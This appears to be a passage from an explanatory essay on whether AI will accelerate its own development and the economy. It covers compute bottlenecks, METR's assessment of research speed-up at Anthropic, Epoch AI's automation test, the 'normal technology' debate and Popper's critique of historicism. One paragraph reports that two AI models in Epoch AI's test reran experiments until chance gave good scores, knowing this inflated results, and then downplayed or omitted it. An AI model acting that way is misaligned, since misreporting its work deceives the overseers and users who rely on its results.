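| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the historical record in 2025 and thought r could plausibly be above 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues reached a similar view of software in 2024, though their evidence varied between fields. Uncertainty about the growth of effort makes the range even wider than the table shows.

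These estimates also come from a period when AI companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips at the same time, so they don't show what would have happened if only one of them had grown. Automating research would add a great deal of labour without adding any chips. If most past progress came from the growth in computing, the estimates are too high for automated research.

### Could computing power stop the loop?

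Researchers test AI ideas mainly by training models, and each test occupies chips for hours, days or months. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. This chip shortage would slow progress less if careful thought could reduce the need for experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones or learn more from small ones.

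Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour and computing can replace each other. If the two start out equally important and σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double effective research effort. If σ is 1 under the same assumption, ten times as many researchers would raise it 3.2-fold. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can increase effort without limit, even with a fixed supply of chips.

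The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would mean r had to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

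They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, so they looked at how far each company shifted from staff to chips. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing. They then measured experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that researchers need tests close in size to the largest models. When the largest model grows tenfold, so does the cost of such a test. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

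The second estimate is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing each company spent on research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company spent on training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which should vary in the data. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The study is more useful for showing how much depends on σ than for estimating it.

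Some evidence suggests that researchers need large experiments. In the estimates above, efficiency improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements have their full effect only at large scale. OpenAI also used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The company presumably runs so many experiments because they are hard to replace with reasoning alone.

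Human work can be a bottleneck too. If people do a tenth of the work on a project and machines do the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI improvement. More efficient AI lets more copies run on the same chips, but people still have to do their tenth of the work. More capable AI takes over some of the remaining human tasks, and if that halves the human share, the limit rises to twenty times. The paper's model covers only this bottleneck and leaves out those in computing.

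Progress may also stall because AI improves some parts of the software more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by just under half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Other improvements have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, a better program can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the neglected part.

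Companies can relieve a shortage of computing by buying more chips, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. This wider economic loop is slower, but it means that a computing bottleneck might delay an acceleration without preventing it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

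METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

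According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI assistance contributes 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI assistance.

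The amount of code written at Anthropic is a cruder sign. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. The estimate depends on how much coding matters to research. In a simple formula that gives coding a weight of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one-fifth, output rises by only about half. Researchers who are twice as productive still won't progress twice as fast if they are waiting for chips.

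The main limitation of METR's estimate is that it covers well-specified tasks with easily checked results, and performance on such tasks can overstate practical usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

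Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic withheld METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Even at face value, the estimate describes a faster trend and not a large jump. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would be less than a year ahead of the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that publicly released models alone could suggest a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But METR's data on unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely.

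### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. In August 2026, the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report was less certain and described a speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

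METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore mainly a forecast. It is significant because Anthropic knows its unreleased models better than anyone else does, but it includes no new measurement of how much AI is speeding up research and does not address whether the acceleration would continue without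 more chips and staff.

### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. While people still do part of the research, the loop sustains itself only if r multiplied by the response of total research effort to better software exceeds 1, so an r above 1 isn't enough on its own. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point takes about 17 per cent more computing or an equivalent improvement in software. With r at 1, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In September 2026 they estimated from engineers' reports that the actual gain per point had been about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents.

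On these figures the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is still enough to make progress much faster. If new chips and staff improve the software by 10 per cent, the better software leads to a further improvement of about 6 per cent, then another 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. In the long run, software would improve two and a half times as fast as without the loop, but the improvement would fade if companies stopped adding chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, and also makes the point that progress can be rapid below it.

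METR's figure may imply that software progress sped up by more than a factor of two, because Anthropic's index reflects growth in training computing as well as better software. If computing kept growing about 4.5-fold a year and software had been improving threefold a year, software progress must have become about three times as fast for overall progress to speed up 1.9-fold. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the index responds to computing in the same way as Epoch AI's. A loop with two-thirds of the required strength could produce such a speed-up, but only after a few years. If the calculation is right, the loop may be stronger than the September estimate, or something else may have contributed.

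Some of the recent acceleration may be a one-time gain from companies using more of their chips to run AI agents, after which progress would continue at a higher but steady rate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, because a share above 1 per cent can't increase another hundredfold.

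A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be spreading while there are still few cases. Cunningham and colleagues found signs that the feedback was getting stronger and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The clearest evidence of such acceleration would be a growth rate that keeps rising while the numbers of chips and staff stay constant, but no company has run an experiment that holds them constant.

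METR's data can't show a finite-time singularity either, because they give only an average rate before October 2025 and another afterwards. A permanent doubling of the pace, a temporary spurt and the beginning of a hyperbola could all produce the same two numbers. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. Even if people are no longer needed for the research by then, progress will keep accelerating only if r is high enough and a shortage of computing power doesn't hold it back.

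### Epoch AI's test of independent research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could already do the whole job of AI research without people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new way to improve an AI model after its initial training. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, with 3,000 hours each on an AI chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

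Neither came close. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After allowing for the slowdown, the figure was 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, although they had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. A company that used such work would need people to check all of it, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

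The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, so Epoch AI could test whether they could carry out a good idea without having to come up with it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without citing its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the idea was also difficult.

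*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar gap in two cases where agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper written by humans. The agents completed all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The post argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, which makes full automation seem closer than it is.

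These results are compatible with METR's. Engineering takes up much of a researcher's time, and AI that does it well can speed up a team even if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Epoch AI's test measured what models could do alone at one point in time, so it can't show how fast they are improving or whether that rate is rising. Owen and Bye think the best models of a year earlier would have scored far lower, and they plan to repeat the test on future models.

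The comparison was also a hard one because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most research ideas fail. A capable human researcher with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might well have found nothing as good. Giving several people the same task and budget would show how far AI is from replacing them.

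## Is AI better understood as an ordinary technology?

AI could improve very quickly and still change the economy slowly, because companies have to turn new models into useful products and their customers have to reorganise work around them. This is the main reason for treating AI as an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. World economic growth has not visibly jumped so far, which is what this view would predict. But many people who expect explosive growth later would also expect normal growth at this stage, so growth figures can't yet show which view is right.

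### From invention to everyday use

The best-known statement of this view is Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), which includes their April 2025 essay of the same name. The two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing products and using them as separate stages. The table gives examples of each stage, some from Narayanan's slides in the newsletter.

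| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Wider adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Company structures, laws and social norms |

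The limits on invention matter least to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they suspect the field is again too attached to one design. But they expect the economic effects to be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Product development is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than twenty years because developers could not put unsafe cars on public roads. Test scores can overstate how ready AI is for such work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work requires judgement that is hard to test.

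In medicine and other risky fields, adoption can lag decades behind invention. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or future, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

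Even where mistakes matter less, many people who try AI rarely use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. Use has grown since then, so the estimate is more useful as a warning against judging AI's effect by the number of users than as a measure of that effect today.

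### The comparison with electricity

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to follow a course similar to that of electricity, drawing on a history by the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in 1882, but electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for about forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of production, which also required new ways of training and managing workers.

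A factory owner who wanted electricity had to wait for power lines and buy motors, while a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. In their September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this difference but think it has made adoption only slightly faster. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

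AI can also do some of the adaptation itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or operate the programs that employees already use. This should shorten product development more than the time needed to change a law or win a hospital's trust. Electricity's slow adoption is therefore good evidence that delays of decades are possible, but it tells us little about how long AI's delay will be.

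### How a few tasks can hold back growth

Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each unit requires ten one-hour tasks that any worker can do. If machines take over one task at no cost, each unit takes nine hours of labour and the same workers can make 11 per cent more. The table shows what happens if machines take over another task every four years.

| Year | Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the last four years (% a year) |
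|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 8 | 5 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 9 | 10 | 18.9 |

Automating five of the ten tasks only doubles output, while automating four more multiplies it by five, to ten times its original level. Output then can't rise further, however good the machines become at those nine tasks, unless people get faster at the last task or machines take it over.

Economists call such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can calculate almost instantly but still need a person to decide what to calculate. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will come late.

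Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to American data. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

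This restraint can be strong. One of their results, explained in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), is that an unlimited supply of software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of its economy. Likewise, in the ten-task example, making a task free saves only the time it used to take. But this calculation covers only the work that software does now. If AI takes over accounting or legal work, more of the economy becomes software, and the gain depends on how much AI takes over.

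Forecasts therefore differ widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones about the medium term.

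The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity remains possible despite weak links, if automation advances fast enough. We can learn from history how much weak links have slowed growth so far, but not how soon machines will take over the remaining ones.

### Could growth still become explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and give three reasons to expect it if AI can do most human work. One is the feedback loop that Roodman described, in which more output pays for more machine researchers. Given their estimate of how much harder ideas are becoming to find, the loop accelerates growth if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase, including machine workers, raises output by at least 60 per cent.

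Growth could also become explosive without new ideas, because companies could add machine workers quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year. But the cost depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all of its output. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. The $15,000 estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

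Their third argument allows for weak links. Even if AI never took over every task, automating most of them within a few years would cause a large one-off rise in output. If people still have to do a share f of all tasks and the rest become almost free, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 every product needs a fixed amount of each task, as in the ten-task example.

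| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of σ below 1/3 pessimistic, because studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States give values between 0.45 and 0.87. Those studies may overstate σ for this purpose, since they could partly be measuring machines taking over tasks, which the formula already counts separately. The formula assumes that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks and that machine labour is almost unlimited. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers in 2023.

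The speed of the gain matters as much as its size. A tenfold rise in output means growth of about 29 per cent a year if it takes nine years, but only 6 per cent if it takes forty. Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore accept every number in the table without expecting explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
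|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The economic and military rewards are too large |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Output could still grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI is too hard to control | Unlikely | It would have to rule out a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Statistical agencies would adapt |
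| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Adding machine workers may be enough |
| People prefer human work | Very unlikely | Output could still rise at least eightfold |
| Earlier inventions had no such effect | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | They are too far away to matter this century |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human tasks. They consider nine objections, each of which is unlikely to block such growth alone, but the combined risk is substantial. If each "unlikely" objection had a 10 per cent chance of blocking it and each "very unlikely" one 3 per cent, and if they were independent, the chance of avoiding all nine would be 52 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which would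 raise the chance of explosive growth, but they also doubt that growth models are reliable so far outside past experience.

Erdil and Besiroglu's replies on regulation and slow automation conflict most with the ordinary-technology view. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers easily got round the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that governments struggle to hold back valuable technology. However, England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, and hospitals or courts may find it easier to enforce limits on their own use of AI.

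They argue that AI would take no more than 30 to 40 years to cross even a very wide gap between the easiest and hardest tasks to automate. This is an estimate of when AI could do the tasks, and it excludes the delays in building products and changing organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity, and asked whether information technology was replacing other inputs easily enough to cause one. If it was, several trends should appear in economic statistics long before growth reached that level.

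One test was whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on information goods. If these goods become very cheap but people spend the money they save on housing and health care, those slower-growing sectors hold back overall economic growth. Other tests were whether productivity and wages were growing faster, whether capital was growing faster relative to output, whether capital owners were receiving a growing share of national income, and whether information technology made up a growing share of capital.

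Only two of the seven tests were positive. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of total capital. Extending those two trends put a singularity at least a century away.

These tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about what AI will do, because Nordhaus's data came from before the recent advances and his date assumes that the old trends continue. In the ten-task example, growth is still below 5 per cent a year when machines do half the work, so a test based on total growth would miss most of the transition. Measures of how much work machines do, such as capital's share of income, would change sooner, but that share can also rise for unrelated reasons, including higher monopoly profits.

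### Gradual change can still be very fast

Whether AI causes a sudden jump is a separate question from how fast it changes the economy. For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for jumps in 37 technological trends. It defined a discontinuity as an advance that brought more than ten years of progress, at the earlier rate, all at once. It found ten events that produced well-supported jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure, and another 53 events that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

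The ten included the first nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, and the transatlantic telegraph of 1858. About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends in the hope of finding a jump. The survey therefore gives some reason to presume that any one advance will continue the earlier trend, though large jumps do sometimes happen.

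Large jumps also do not always have large effects. Another of the ten events was the opening of the George Washington Bridge in 1931, which almost doubled the record span for a suspension bridge but did not transform the world economy.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, by contrast, expects a slow take-off to bring large changes earlier than a sudden leap would, because AI systems weaker than the most powerful ones would already be transforming the economy. He defines a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year, about five times the rate of recent decades.

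By this definition, AI could develop without any discontinuity and the ordinary-technology forecast could still be badly wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan need evidence that the effects will be slow, and the history of electricity is more useful for that than a survey of jumps. The anonymous critic in *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that gradual early effects don't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

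### Why mathematics is an easier case for AI

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it does in chess. Mathematics is a natural test of that claim.

Mathematics is unusually free of the obstacles they describe. A computer can check a proof without endangering anyone, and a proof needs no factory, customers or licence. In these respects mathematics is more like chess than medicine. Even very difficult mathematical work by AI is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will run a hospital.

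A single proof also cannot establish a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because a problem is either solved or unsolved and has no earlier rate of progress. Researchers could look for a discontinuity by counting how many problems from a fixed list AI solved each year.

### Programming, science and economic growth

According to the weak-links argument, faster coding will not bring an equal rise in finished software, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on a firm that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share later reversed did not rise. As the paper's title suggests, the next bottleneck is human review.

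Science shows a similar pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Kapoor and Narayanan warned in 2025 that competition between researchers could absorb the gains. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. The extra papers may contain important results, but people still have to find and understand them.

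Overall economic growth shows no sign of a sudden change. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, slightly less than in 2025. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite these observations as consistent with their view of the labour market.

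The figures are evidence against forecasts of immediate economic upheaval, but much weaker evidence against a later acceleration. Large language models came into wide use only in late 2022, and Hanson's next growth mode would be nearly invisible in world output at first. A better test would be whether reviewing code, testing ideas and managing projects still delay finished products as AI learns to do these tasks, because if they don't, the bottlenecks were temporary.

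### How Kapoor and Narayanan have replied

In their September 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan say that readers should not become more sceptical of their view after a new breakthrough or more sympathetic to it after a disappointing model, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI advances rapidly. This is consistent with what they wrote earlier, but it means that only evidence about those effects could refute their main claim, and they expect the effects to take decades. They also describe the core of their argument as almost tautological to anyone who already accepts it.

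"AI as Normal Technology" also makes some narrower predictions that are easier to test. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did, the effects could spread without companies having to reorganise first.

They have also become more impressed by AI agents. In 2025 they described unreliability as a major barrier to agents that could automate real-world tasks. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They and their co-authors objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records needed to check for copying. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents could make progress on certain kinds of work for very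 long periods with little or no human help.

Self-improving AI poses a more serious challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even an AI that redesigned itself would still face limits outside its own design, such as the time needed for drug trials. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes that concession more important. But the finding does not show that the outside limits have weakened, because METR measured the models and not their effect on the economy.

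Comparing AI to ordinary technology is least reassuring when it comes to misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been gradual, but thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that restricting access to AI would be costly and hard to enforce, because the methods are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, computer networks and other likely targets.

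They agree with Thompson, however, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system safely, while a criminal could use the same system to attack the hospital's computers on the day it is released. Jones adds that weak links can increase the harm, because damage to one can disrupt a whole system.

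## Do these frames find a direction in history or impose one?

Growth in world output has sped up over the long run, and AI now speeds up AI research. Anyone who concludes that history must therefore reach a singularity or pass through an AI stage goes beyond the data. The philosopher Karl Popper called theories of historical necessity historicism and argued that they could not be scientific. His argument works well against unconditional forecasts, such as a fixed date for the singularity, but not against forecasts that depend on stated conditions. The heads of AI companies make both kinds of forecast, sometimes in the same essay.

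### Popper's argument against laws of history

Popper criticised theories that claim to predict human development by discovering its laws, patterns or trends. According to McDonough's *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (2021), these included the theories of Hegel, Marx and Auguste Comte, whose three stages influenced Henry Adams. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

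Popper supported the premise about knowledge by pointing out that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. Someone predicting in 1850 how antibiotics would change medicine would have needed to know much of what their discoverers later found out. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he couldn't foresee later advances in food production. Popper also offered a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, even a superintelligent machine couldn't foresee all its own discoveries.

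Popper also objects that human history has happened only once. In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, he says that scientists must test a supposed law on new cases, and that watching a single caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. This is a serious problem for Hanson's growth modes, which rest on two past accelerations on one planet. It is less serious for a forecast built from parts that researchers can test separately, such as how AI performance changes with computing power, which companies have measured by training many models.

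Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He pointed out that a trend such as population growth could persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later, von Foerster and colleagues published their formula for world population, and the growth rate peaked eight years after that.

### Can anyone forecast AI, then?

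Popper's premise is about what people will discover, while many technology forecasts are about how fast performance will improve. Moore's law gave good forecasts of transistor numbers for decades, although nobody knew in advance how engineers would achieve them. Similarly, Kurzweil was roughly right about when software models of human intelligence would arrive, although he was wrong about the discoveries that would produce them.

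One such success doesn't show that the method is reliable. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. The score depends on who judges whether a loosely worded forecast came true, so it would be more informative if someone had set the scoring rules beforehand.

Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and some forecasts of AI have this form. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites the finding that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He adds that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he says the trend is not certain to continue. Companies' ability to keep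 adding computing power depends on what investors, chip factories and governments do, which can't be predicted from a law relating computing power to performance.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between "technological prediction" and "prophecy". Popper illustrated the distinction with a typhoon. Warning that one is coming is prophecy, because nobody can stop it, while saying how to build a shelter that will survive it is technological prediction. The singularity has features of both, since people would build the machines but supposedly couldn't understand what came next. Forecasters who treat it as unstoppable give people less reason to ask what could be built differently.

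Kurzweil often treats the direction of history as inevitable. *Googling the Future* points out that he says what "will" happen after the singularity, never what "may", and compares him to Karl Marx and Herbert Spencer. Fisher and Severini report that in 2020 the economist Graeme Snooks similarly accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism and called for a more dynamic model of how societies develop. That is a fair criticism of the milestone plots, which offer no tested causal explanation. But Snooks still wanted a general model of human and cosmic history, so he objected to Kurzweil's method more than to his ambition.

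A defender could say that Kurzweil describes a tendency, not an unavoidable outcome. Mises Wire mentions the same defence of Marx. This defence protects a theory from Popper's argument, but the theory can then no longer support a firm date, because other forces may be stronger than the tendency. The models of AI research described earlier are more informative, because researchers can check their conditions for continued acceleration before the outcome arrives.

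### Transformationalists and sceptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's long-term effects are mostly philosophical disagreements about history, not technical ones about AI. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be.

| Position | Typical view | Examples |
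|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Vinge, Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible | Bostrom |
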